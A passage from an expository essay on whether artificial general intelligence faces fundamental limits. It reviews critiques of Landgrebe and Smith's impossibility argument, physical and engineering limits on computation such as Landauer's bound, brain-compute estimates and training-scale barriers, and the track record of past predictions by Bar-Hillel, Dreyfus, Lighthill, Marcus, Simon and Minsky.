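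They add that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one history and would not predict the open world around it. But a brain doesn't predict the world in that sense either. When you join a conversation, you don't know where it will go, and you respond to each remark as it comes. A simulated brain could do the same if it heard the remarks.

### From "is not" to "cannot"

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, says that when Landgrebe and Smith claim that complex systems can't be modelled, they confuse the idea that nobody knows a method that works with the idea that no such method could exist. They give plenty of evidence for the first idea, but their conclusion requires the second.

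Their argument needs an extra premise, that mathematicians will never find suitable methods beyond the ones they have now. Rapaport sees no reason to believe this. Before Newton and Leibniz invented calculus, physicists might have concluded by the same reasoning that mathematics could not describe the motion of the planets.

Landgrebe and Smith did consider new mathematics in their book. They expected mathematicians to discover new kinds of model, but thought modelling complex systems would take a greater advance than calculus, and cited the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such an advance. Rapaport replies that even two great physicists can be wrong about what later mathematicians will do. Newcomb, also a distinguished scientist, was wrong about flying machines.

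The book also claims that modelling a brain is mathematically impossible, like solving the halting problem. But Turing's proof derives a contradiction from assuming that a solution exists, and Landgrebe and Smith derive no contradiction from assuming that somebody has modelled a brain. They also compare human-level machines to perpetual motion machines, which the conservation of energy rules out. They appeal to the thermodynamics of complex systems, but no known law of thermodynamics rules out a program with human abilities.

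So they haven't proved their conclusion, though it could still be true. The long failure to model brains and other complex systems might count as some evidence for it. Whether it does depends, as with the small AI projects that Papert discussed, on how likely the failure would have been if good models were possible but very hard to find.

### How good does the model have to be?

Rapaport also thinks that AI doesn't need the kind of model Landgrebe and Smith have in mind. He distinguishes between emulating a skill, which means going through the same steps as a person, and simulating it, which means getting the same results by any method. He thinks simulation is enough for AI, and quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." A machine only has to get within the range of human ability, whereas emulating the human brain raises the awkward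 question of whose brain to emulate, since no two are alike.

A good model also leaves things out. To fly a hot-air balloon, you need to know the temperature and pressure of the gas, but the position of each molecule would be a distraction. An ordinary passenger balloon contains hundreds of times more molecules than the 10²⁶ particles that Landgrebe and Smith count in a brain. Rapaport points out that brains themselves use very incomplete models of the world, and he suspects that they couldn't work otherwise.

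He accuses Landgrebe and Smith of demanding perfection. For example, they wrote that self-driving cars need the sort of reliability that mathematical proof provides, but human drivers aren't that reliable. They complained that programs fail to understand puns and may answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question, but people sometimes do the same.

Landgrebe and Smith have denied that perfection plays any part in their argument, and Simon confirms that by an adequate model they mean one whose predictions are accurate enough for the task. But if an approximate model will do, showing that brains are chaotic and non-ergodic isn't enough. Chaos rules out exact long-range predictions, but people successfully predict many things about one another without them. Landgrebe and Smith would have to say how accurate a model must be for human-level ability and show that no model can be that accurate.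 Simon doubts that they can. The motion of three bodies under gravity has no practical, general exact solution, but NASA's approximations are good enough to send spacecraft to asteroids.

Simon also compares building a mind to modeling hurricanes. Forecasters can't predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that produce realistic hurricanes. Reproducing one person's mind exactly would be like making that forecast, but a thinking machine only requires a new mind of the right general kind. Simon admits that nobody has yet shown that such a mind can be built.

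He is also unconvinced that people cope with complex systems as well as Landgrebe and Smith suggest. Individuals do badly in hurricanes and stock market crashes, and some of their best tools for dealing with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. If imperfect models are enough for coping, machines can use them too, and if they aren't, people can't cope either.

A critic could still claim that only a complex system can be intelligent and that no program is one. Simon answers that programs can have many of the seven features. In the mathematician John Conway's simulation, the Game of Life, squares on a grid turn on and off according to a few simple rules, and very complicated patterns develop. Neural network training is often non-ergodic, because the network can get stuck in one of many mediocre solutions and never reach the others. Landgrebe and Smith have replied that such programs merely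 imitate some of the output of complex systems. But to show that this matters, they would have to name a human ability that the imitation can't provide.

### Evolution had no model of the brain

Natural selection produced human brains without equations, predictions or any understanding of intelligence. In the nineteenth century, Robert Mackenzie Beverley tried to ridicule Darwin's theory by arguing that it implied you can make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Rapaport reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett accepts this as an accurate description of the theory, and thinks Turing showed something similar about computers, which is that a machine can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

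Evolution is therefore a counterexample to any general rule that intelligence can't arise without an adequate model of it. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that their premise is about engineering. Evolution worked on living matter instead of programs, and they doubt that engineers could reproduce the process on a computer, because nobody has an adequate mathematical model of evolution either.

But engineers already make programs whose skills they can't describe. To train a neural network to recognise faces, they choose a network, a set of examples and a way of scoring the answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights. Landgrebe and Smith count the finished network as a mathematical model too, an "implicit" one, but nobody had to understand the skill first. To defend their premise, they have to show not only that scientists can't write down the equations of the mind, but also that no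 process of trial and correction, on a computer or in the real world, can find a program that is good enough.

Natural selection shaped our ancestors' brains in environments without algebra, aeroplanes or written language, yet their descendants learnt to cope with all three. Some argue that AI faces a fundamental limit because the future will always differ from its training data, but the human example shows that such a difference is not by itself a barrier to intelligence. It doesn't prove that a program can adapt as well as people do.

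The growth of a child also shows that making a brain doesn't require describing every particle in it. The human genome has about three billion chemical letters of four kinds, so at two bits per letter it would fit into less than a gigabyte. The cells that read the genome and the years of upbringing contribute much more information, but nobody has to specify the state of 10²⁶ particles. Turing suggested in 1950 that researchers might build a program like a child's mind and then educate it, and Rapaport thinks this could still be a way forward.

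Evolution, however, took vast numbers of animals and more than 500 million years to produce the human brain. Simulating the whole process on a computer might take more energy than anyone could supply. Engineers may be able to take shortcuts, because they can choose a goal, keep useful designs, and avoid waiting for generations of animals to grow up. How much computing they would still need depends partly on how much a brain does, and on how efficiently the laws of physics allow a machine to do the same work.

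## Do the laws of physics leave room for machines that match the brain?

Every computer needs time and energy to do its work. Tim Dettmers, who researches how to run AI models efficiently, has written an essay called *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He complains that most people who think about AGI discuss it like a philosophical thought experiment and overlook that "computation is physical" (reposted by a blogger as *Quoting Tim Dettmers*, 2025). He is right that physics limits computers, but it limits brains too. We can calculate how much room the known laws of physics leave for a machine to match a brain's speed and energy use.

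### The cost of erasing a bit

A computer stores information as bits, each of which is 0 or 1. One of its basic parts, an AND gate, takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and the gate has lost the information about which they were.

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that losing information has a minimum cost. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains why. At the smallest scale, the laws of physics never turn two different states into the same one, so the information has to go somewhere. If it doesn't go into another part of the computer, it goes into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. For each bit lost, the heat is at least

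kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, T is the temperature above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature, 300 degrees above absolute zero, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. At a minimum of 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, that is enough to erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, in a computer or a brain.

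Landauer's bound applies to erasing bits, and a computer can calculate without erasing any. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, erases nothing, because you can work out the input from the output. A reversible version of an AND gate uses three bits. The first two stay the same, and the third flips only if both of them are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the answer, and you still have both inputs. Lloyd reports that John von Neumann speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must dissipate kT ln 2 of energy, which turned out to be false. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible steps like these are enough for any computation.

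### How much does a brain compute?

To compare a brain with a computer, we need to estimate how much arithmetic it would take to reproduce what the brain does. Researchers usually count floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimating the answer. The one he trusts most starts by counting signals. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each receives 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. If one floating-point operation (FLOP) is enough to represent the effect of a signal, matching the brain takes the same number of FLOP a second. Allowing up to a hundred FLOP per signal, to cover learning and other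 complications, raises the top of the range to 10¹⁷.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He thinks there is a less than 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹ FLOP per second.

Estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain vary widely because neuroscientists disagree about how much of the detail inside a nerve cell matters. If a cell only adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold, computing this a hundred times a second for every nerve cell in the brain takes about 10¹³ FLOP a second. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the electric currents through a cell's membrane, takes about 10¹⁷. Running one very detailed model of a single cell for the whole brain might take 10²⁴, though Carlsmith calls that figure especially rough.

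Carlsmith also tried scaling up from the retina, whose circuits scientists understand unusually well. An older estimate, which assumed that the retina only detects edges and movement, implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations a second for the whole brain. Newer neural networks that predict the retina's signals imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. He gives these figures less weight, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. He warns that he isn't a neuroscientist, and that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low numbers.

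At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, a computer running on 20 watts could erase up to seven million bits per operation. At 10¹⁷ it could erase 70,000, which is still plenty, but at 10²¹ it could erase only seven. At 10²⁴, it would need 2,900 watts even if it erased only one bit per operation.

The brain runs on 20 watts, so it can't be erasing bits at that rate. This suggests that the most detailed models include much that doesn't matter to thought, but it doesn't prove it, because a simulation can use more energy than the thing it simulates. For example, a pendulum swinging in a vacuum gives off almost no heat, while an ordinary computer calculating its path gives off heat at every step.

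A machine can also use more power than the brain's 20 watts. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts. The table shows what Carlsmith's figures would require if H100s ran at full speed and electricity cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. It leaves out cooling and other equipment.

| FLOP a second needed | H100 chips | Power | Electricity per hour |
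|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 700 watts | 7 cents |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | 70 kilowatts | $7 |
| 10²¹ | 1,000,000 | 700 megawatts | $70,000 |

On Carlsmith's central estimate, a single chip already does enough arithmetic to match the brain, though it uses 35 times as much power. If the true figure is 10²¹ operations per second, a machine matching one person would need about as much electricity as a large power station produces, which would be extremely expensive but not impossible. These estimates don't show that anyone has the right software or that one chip has enough memory.

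### Slow nerves and fast light

No signal can travel faster than light, so a signal always takes some time to cross a machine. But signals in the brain travel far more slowly than light. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, and many fibres in the brain are much slower. At 120 metres a second, a signal takes 1.25 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a brain. Light covers the same distance in half a nanosecond, 2.5 million times as fast.

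If signals travelled at the speed of light, two parts of a machine could be 375 kilometres apart and still exchange messages as quickly as two ends of a brain do. Real cables and switches are slower, but messages between parts of a machine in one building would still take much less time than messages across a brain.

Engineers worry about the speed of light because their chips' clock cycles are so short. An H100 chip runs through 1.83 billion cycles a second, and light travels only 16 centimetres in one of them. A nerve signal needs 1.25 milliseconds to cross the brain, and the chip completes more than two million cycles in that time.

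### One kilogram of matter

Quantum mechanics also limits how fast a computer can work, because no physical system can change instantly. Lloyd uses a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, which says that a system with average energy E needs a time of at least

πħ/2E

to move from one state to another that is completely distinguishable from it. Here ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. Dividing the energy among many parts doesn't help, since each part then works more slowly and the total stays the same.

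By Einstein's formula, one kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. A one-kilogram computer could therefore perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, and only if it used all of that energy for logic. In an ordinary laptop, nearly all of the energy is locked up in the laptop's particles. Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone will ever reach the limits he calculated.

*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers Lloyd's bound by a factor of a thousand for a computer that does many things at once and a billion for one that works step by step. For a more realistic machine that stores its information in atomic nuclei, the paper puts the maximum for step-by-step work at about 10³⁹ operations a second.

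These are elementary operations on bits, and one FLOP may take thousands of them. Even if it took a million, 10³⁹ operations would equal 10³³ FLOP, a trillion times the 10²¹ that Carlsmith thinks a computer is unlikely to need. So the limits on what a kilogram of matter can compute lie far above anything a brain is likely to do.

### How much better can chips get?

Chips could get much closer to the physical limits than they are now. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how much engineers could improve the energy efficiency of CMOS, the transistor technology in almost all of today's processors.

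Transistors can't work reliably at Landauer's minimum energy, because random heat motion would keep flipping the bits. Ho and colleagues assume that each switch will always use between about 10 and 350 times that minimum. They also assume that even multiplying two 4-bit numbers will take between 30 and 3,000 switches.

The wires also use energy, which depends on their length and on the square of the voltage. Halving the voltage would cut this energy to a quarter, but at very low voltages transistors leak current and make errors. Moving data a long way uses especially large amounts of energy. According to figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while reading a single bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5,000. Fetching one 16-bit number from that chip therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as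 doing arithmetic with it.

Their central estimate is that CMOS chips can become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, though the true figure could easily be five times higher or lower. At the central estimate, 20 watts would power about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, six times what Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain. The machine that needed 10²¹ FLOP a second would draw 3.4 megawatts instead of 700 megawatts.

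The efficiency of AI chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. If that continued, chips would achieve the 200-fold improvement needed to reach this ceiling in about 21 years, in the mid-2040s. The ceiling applies only to the kinds of chips Ho and colleagues considered, which exclude those that use reversible steps, compute with light, or do arithmetic inside the memory. They regard reversible designs as very difficult to build in CMOS, but no law of physics forbids such designs.

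### Why more chips eventually stop helping

Delays and data movement matter most when companies train a large neural network, dividing the work among tens of thousands of chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, worked out how large a three-month training run could get before the chips spent too much of their time waiting.

Most of the work in training is multiplying large tables of numbers. We can picture one chip's share of a multiplication as a cube. The cube's volume is the number of individual multiplications, and its surface determines how much data the chip has to move. If the cube's side is 1,000, the chip does a billion multiplications and moves three million numbers, or 333 multiplications for each number moved. If you divide the same job among a thousand times as many chips, each gets a cube with a side of 100, so it does a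 million multiplications and moves 30,000 numbers, or only 33 for each. If the job is divided among enough chips, they can calculate faster than the data arrives.

Some steps also have to wait for earlier ones. The network processes a batch of examples, adjusts its weights, and only then starts the next batch. Within a batch, each layer needs the output of the layer before it. Suppose a run needs a billion batches, and each passes forwards and backwards through 200 layers. That makes 400 billion steps in a row, however many chips are used. For the run to finish in three months, or about 7.8 million seconds, each step can take at most about 20 millionths of a second, including the time that chips spend exchanging results.

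Light crosses a 100-metre hall in a third of a millionth of a second, so in this example its travel time is a small part of the time allowed. Faster switches and chips could therefore reduce the delay considerably.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that, with the technology of 2024, chips begin to lose efficiency in training runs of more than about 10²⁸ FLOP. That was a hundred times the largest run at the time, and about three years away at recent rates of growth. The best available connections could postpone the loss of efficiency to about 10³⁰ FLOP. Delays would make runs above about 10³¹ FLOP infeasible, a limit that was about seven years away.

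Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call these "fundamental barriers", but the barriers depend on how people train networks now. Larger batches, or networks with fewer and wider layers, would mean fewer steps in a row. Letting a run last a year instead of three months would also move the barriers. Better hardware might allow runs up to a hundred times larger, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say that going further would require new training methods, which may be hard to find. Their calculation uses a simplified network, and they say they can't give a firm guarantee because methods could change unexpectedly.

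Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so at Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, a brain does the equivalent of about 10²⁴ FLOP by age 30. The largest training run of 2024 used about a hundred times as much. If Carlsmith's figure is right, a machine that learned as efficiently as a person would stay far below the barriers, although a person also starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. Even at 10²¹ FLOP a second, the total would be about 10³⁰ FLOP, which is below the point where delays make a training run infeasible.

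### Shortages that could last for decades

Electricity may stop the growth of training runs before delays do. A three-month run of 10²⁸ FLOP on H100s would draw about 900 megawatts even if every chip worked at full speed. A run of 10³¹ FLOP would draw 900 gigawatts, roughly twice the average electricity use of the United States. At the maximum energy efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimate for CMOS, the larger run would draw between four and five gigawatts.

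These trends can't continue together for long. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that training runs grow 4.2 times a year. Chip efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, which is only about 1.3 times a year. If runs stay the same length, their power draw must grow about 3.2 times a year, or roughly 360 times in five years. Computing with shorter numbers can save some energy, but the power supply can't keep growing that fast.

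Money is a related constraint. According to Ho and colleagues, an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023, while the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. A million H100s would have cost $30 billion. As chips get cheaper, electricity will make up more of the cost, and its price will limit how cheap computing can get.

Programmers can sometimes make up for a shortage of one computing resource by using more of another. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes of memory to store the strength of every synapse. Izhikevich didn't have that much, so his program recomputed the connections at every step, which took extra computation.

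Engineers also use the word "wall" for many obstacles that more equipment can remove. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a mathematical model of machine-learning hardware, includes an "Ingestion Wall", which a system hits when its chips can process training examples faster than storage can supply them. If the chips can process five gigabytes of video a second but storage delivers only four, the chips are idle a fifth of the time. Faster storage would fix this. Training on text rarely has this problem because it usually needs less than a megabyte a second.

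A shortage of training examples can be harder to fix. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go, generated its own by playing 4.9 million games against itself. This worked because the rules of Go determine who has won. Nobody has an equally quick and cheap way to score a new medical treatment or a plan for running a school, so a machine may have to wait for results from the real world.

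Any of these practical obstacles could last for decades, as the practical obstacles to fusion power have. Fusion powers the Sun, so the laws of physics allow it. Engineers have been trying to build fusion power stations since the 1950s, but none yet supplies electricity to the public. Someone who predicted in 1960 that fusion would not power homes by 2020 was right, even though no fundamental limit prevented it. Anyone forecasting AI in 2050 has to take shortages as seriously as fundamental limits.

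But the brain's efficiency suggests that these shortages of power and data come from present methods. The brain runs on 20 watts. Someone who played ten games of Go a day for 50 years would finish with fewer than 200,000 games, less than a twentieth as many as AlphaGo Zero played. A method as efficient as the brain would need far less power and data than today's training runs, but nobody knows how long it will take to find one.

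## What became of earlier predictions that machines would stop short?

People have been predicting where machines would stop short for almost as long as computers have existed, and some of the predictions are now old enough to check. Four of the best known are Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's on translation (1960), Hubert Dreyfus's on chess (1965), James Lighthill's on general-purpose AI (1973) and Gary Marcus's on deep learning (2022). Most were more careful than the versions people often repeat, which say flatly that machines would never succeed.

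### "The box was in the pen"

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) doubted that a machine working alone would ever translate as well as an average qualified translator. He imagined a story in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing implement or an enclosure for a small child, and most languages use different words for the two, so a translator has to choose. English readers choose the playpen at once because they know a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen.

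Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to make this choice. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start research on machine translation, had suggested that a program could work out a word's meaning from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for readers who already know about the world. A machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Even an encyclopedia would not list everything people know. If you know that a room contains exactly eight chairs, you also know that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end.

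But he conceded that one could envisage a machine drawing such inferences, and objected only that nobody had seriously proposed how to build one. His conclusion varies too. In the demonstration, an appendix to his survey *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he says that the goal is out of the question for "the foreseeable future". In the survey itself, he says he can almost prove it unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". So he did claim impossibility, but his argument supports only great difficulty.

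The prediction held for decades. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text, and that none was expected soon. The US government then cancelled its funding for translation projects. Macklovitch (1995) still cited the pen sentence as evidence that translation requires knowledge of the world and the ability to reason about it.

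Programs that learn from examples have since replaced the hand-written rules of Bar-Hillel's day, and current language models usually interpret "pen" correctly. His broader claim about quality is harder to judge. Researchers at Microsoft announced in 2018 that their system had matched human translators on Chinese news, but other researchers found that professional translators preferred the human versions when they read whole articles. People still check machine translations of contracts and novels, but no longer mainly because of ambiguities like "pen".

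In an earlier and better forecast, Bar-Hillel (1953) wrote that accurate automatic translation would need storage for trillions of bits, programs that could learn, or a combination of the two. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights, which it learned from text. At 16 bits each, they take up 2.8 trillion bits.

Bar-Hillel also used numbers to illustrate his warning that researchers had solved the easy problems first. In his example, 16 words in a 20-word Russian sentence have only one possible English translation, and the other four have three each. That leaves 3⁴, or 81, versions of the sentence, down from perhaps tens of thousands. Bar-Hillel expected the last fifth of the problem to take many times as much effort as the rest, and he recommended that machines and human editors work together in the meantime. Masterman (1959), answering an early version of his argument, preferred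 to keep translation fully automatic and accept results that were "reasonably idiomatic".

### Dreyfus and chess

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". He was describing the programs of the time, though he is often said to have claimed that a computer would never play good chess. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and it beat him soundly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with Dreyfus's remark as its only comment. Dreyfus complained that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

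That was fair but incomplete. He had called the difficulty with chess "only a practical objection", because a machine could in principle work through every possible game. A few pages later, he argued that if programmers kept refining the rules of thumb in their programs, the limits would become "a matter of principle", and he concluded that "the boundary is near".

His reason was that chess players first "zero in" on an interesting part of the board and then "count out" what would happen if they made particular moves there. A human player considers fewer than a hundred positions before moving, so something must first direct attention to the right ones. Dreyfus thought that digital computers could only count out, and that in chess the number of possibilities soon becomes unmanageable. A player has about 30 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead (three by each player) means examining 30⁶ sequences,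 or 729 million. In draughts (checkers), where there are about seven legal moves, the figure is 7⁶, or about 118,000.

Papert replied that this was only a difference of quantity, which a bigger computer might overcome. Programmers also found a way to examine far fewer sequences without missing anything. Suppose you have found a move that keeps the game level, and are now considering another. If your opponent's first reply to it wins your queen for nothing, you can reject the move without looking at the other replies. If a program using this method always examines the best moves first, it can look 12 moves ahead by examining about 1.5 billion sequences instead of 5 × 10¹⁷. At 200 million sequences a second, that takes seven seconds instead of 84 years.

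IBM's Deep Blue, which could examine about 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. It won mostly by counting out, so Dreyfus was wrong that this could not produce excellent chess. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself, beat Stockfish, one of the best conventional programs, while examining about a thousandth as many positions a second. AlphaZero runs on digital computers and uses a neural network to pick out the promising moves, which is very like zeroing in.

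In a review of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser (2016) judges that Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He adds that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a digital computer programmed by those methods. On that reading, Dreyfus had found a limit of those methods. But Dreyfus also wrote that a digital computer lacks the human tolerance for ambiguity "by definition", which is hard to read as a remark about one style of programming.

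Greenblatt's program played creditable tournament chess, and Papert thought this left Dreyfus with an awkward choice. If Dreyfus dismissed the program's play as insignificant, his "near" boundary might be too far out to keep machines below ordinary human ability. If he accepted it as significant, his way of locating the boundary had already failed once.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

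In the early 1970s, the chairman of Britain's Science Research Council commissioned an independent report to help the council decide how much AI research to fund. He chose James Lighthill, a mathematician famous for his work on fluids. McCarthy notes in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous knowledge of the field. Lighthill's report, *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), sorted the research into three categories. Category A was automation for practical purposes, and category C was the use of computers to study the brain. Category B was the building of robots, which was supposed to link the other two, and Lighthill considered it a failure.

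He blamed the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in possibilities that also makes it hopeless to check every route a travelling salesman could take. If a robot can take any of ten actions at each step and needs a plan of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible plans. A computer that checked a billion a second would need about 3,000 years. But if the robot knows that it has to pass through three particular doors, one after every five steps, it can plan each of the four stretches separately. It then has only 400,000 short plans to check (4 × 10⁵). A machine can avoid the explosion by using knowledge of the particular problem, but somebody has to supply that knowledge or the machine has to learn it.

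According to the encyclopaedia article *Lighthill report*, Lighthill expected that within 25 years, by about 1998, category A would become ordinary engineering, category C would join psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon category B. This was a forecast about researchers, and he did not claim to have proved anything impossible.

His diagnosis held up at first. The commercial successes of the 1980s were "expert systems", programs filled with specialists' knowledge of one narrow subject. Muehlhauser quotes an estimate that one of them, which configured orders for new computers, was saving its owner $40 million a year by 1986. But researchers did not abandon category B. They were still building robots in 1998, and chatbots can now discuss almost any subject, using knowledge they learned from text instead of rules that specialists wrote.

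The lean years after Lighthill's report are weak evidence that he was right, because the report helped cause them. The British government ended support for AI research in all but two universities on the basis of the report. The 1966 report on translation had a similar effect in the United States, as did *Perceptrons* on neural networks. The British decision was partly about the purpose of the funding, and *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) uses the controversy over Lighthill's report to examine how scientists connect research with practical applications.

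### Marcus and the wall

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022. Deep learning, the method behind today's language models, is the training of neural networks with many layers. The essay is more tentative than its title. Marcus wrote that the field might already be running into limits on what larger networks could achieve, and was perhaps approaching diminishing returns.

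One of his two main reasons was that deep learning works well when rough answers will do but is unreliable in unusual situations. One of his examples was a Tesla that failed to recognise a person carrying a stop sign in the middle of a road. His other reason was that the "scaling laws", which describe how a network's errors fall as it grows, are observations that may not hold for ever and don't measure understanding. His claim was therefore about the limit of a method. He proposed combining neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he ended the essay with some optimism about AI.

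The title was wrong as a forecast of an imminent halt. ChatGPT came out eight months later and GPT-4 a year later. GPT-4, still a neural network trained mainly to predict text, was much better than its predecessors at examinations, programming and conversation. But Marcus was right that making models larger would not by itself make them reliable, since GPT-4 also stated falsehoods confidently. Many later systems also write and run ordinary computer code, which Marcus counts as support for the combination he recommended. His critics can reply that the neural network writes the code, so these systems still depend mainly on the method he doubted.

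### The optimists did no better

Marcus's essay begins with a failed prediction that machines would succeed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would be better at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ and train radiologists.

Optimists had been making similar mistakes since the 1950s. The table gives some of the best-known forecasts by Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field, and by the mathematician I. J. Good.

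| Forecast | Implied deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1957: a computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | None by the deadline; in 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, which people had stated in the 1930s |
| Simon, 1960: machines will be capable of any work a man can do | 1980 | Not achieved |
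| Good, 1962: machines will take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 | Not achieved; by 1970 Good had moved his date for a machine cleverer than any person to about 1994 |
| Minsky, 1967: the problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Not achieved by the late 1990s |

In 1960, Simon predicted that people would keep an advantage over machines in rough manual work and face-to-face services, but this doesn't weaken his claim about what machines would be capable of. He was applying the economic principle of comparative advantage, which says that people will do the jobs where machines are least superior, even if machines could do every job. Muehlhauser, however, doubts that Simon's forecast was about human-level machine intelligence because of this prediction.

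The most extravagant forecast may have been invented. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser has other reasons to distrust the article, including its reference to Alan Turing as "Ronald". In 1961 Minsky had said only that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". No machine had done so when he died in 2016, but the word "may" makes it hard to call that forecast wrong.

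### How often are such predictions wrong?

We can't use these four cases to estimate how often predictions that machines will stop short have turned out wrong, though knowing that rate would help us judge new ones. Only Bar-Hillel clearly claimed that a task was impossible for machines. Dreyfus wavered, Lighthill forecast that researchers would give up, and Marcus criticised one method. To estimate the rate, we would need many more predictions of the same type, chosen without knowing how they turned out.

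People remember the predictions that failed spectacularly. Suppose critics made 20 predictions about what machines would never do, and each had an even chance of being wrong. If you picked four at random, all four would be wrong only about one time in 16. But if you searched all 20 for four that were wrong, you would find them more than 99% of the time.

The record is also biased against predictions that machines will never do something, because waiting can show that they are wrong but, without a proof, can't show that they are right. Suppose ten critics each name something they say machines will never do, and five of them are right. Sixty years later, engineers have done three of the ten things. The other seven predictions are still open, so the record shows three wrong and none right, even though half of the critics are right.

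A forecast with a date can count as a failure even if the predicted event happens later. Simon's chess forecast counts as one because it came true 30 years late. But for the question of whether machines face a fundamental limit, the fact that a computer did beat the champion matters more than the date.

Muehlhauser found the same problem with the collection of optimistic forecasts. It contains 65 predictions of when human-level machine intelligence or something like it would arrive, but 46 of them come from three sources: early AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and one series of interviews. He thinks people from other social circles might have found quite different forecasts, and he warns against drawing strong conclusions from the collection.

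A 1972 survey is less open to this objection because its respondents weren't chosen for having said something memorable. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would have the intelligence of an adult human. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. Nearly 60% expected it by 2022 and were wrong, but the largest group gave the most cautious answer, which suggests a more cautious field than Simon and Minsky's forecasts do.

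The mathematician Claude Shannon made good forecasts that are easy to forget. At a 1961 panel discussion, he said that translation and pattern recognition might require a different type of computer, in which no single component did a simple, easily described job, and that it would be very hard to invent. Two years later he wrote that research on imitating networks of nerve cells had a long-range future, but that he didn't expect spectacular results within a decade or two without a breakthrough in the study of the nervous system. Neural networks now translate and recognise patterns, and their individual units seldom have simple jobs, although the networks run on digital computers. Shannon saw much the same weaknesses in the programs of his day as Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus did, but he left open whether someone would find a way to overcome them.

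## Do today's systems show signs of approaching a limit?

If AI were approaching a fundamental limit, we would expect each large increase in effort to bring a smaller gain than the last, and results to approach a fixed value whatever the method. Electrons show this pattern as they approach the speed of light.

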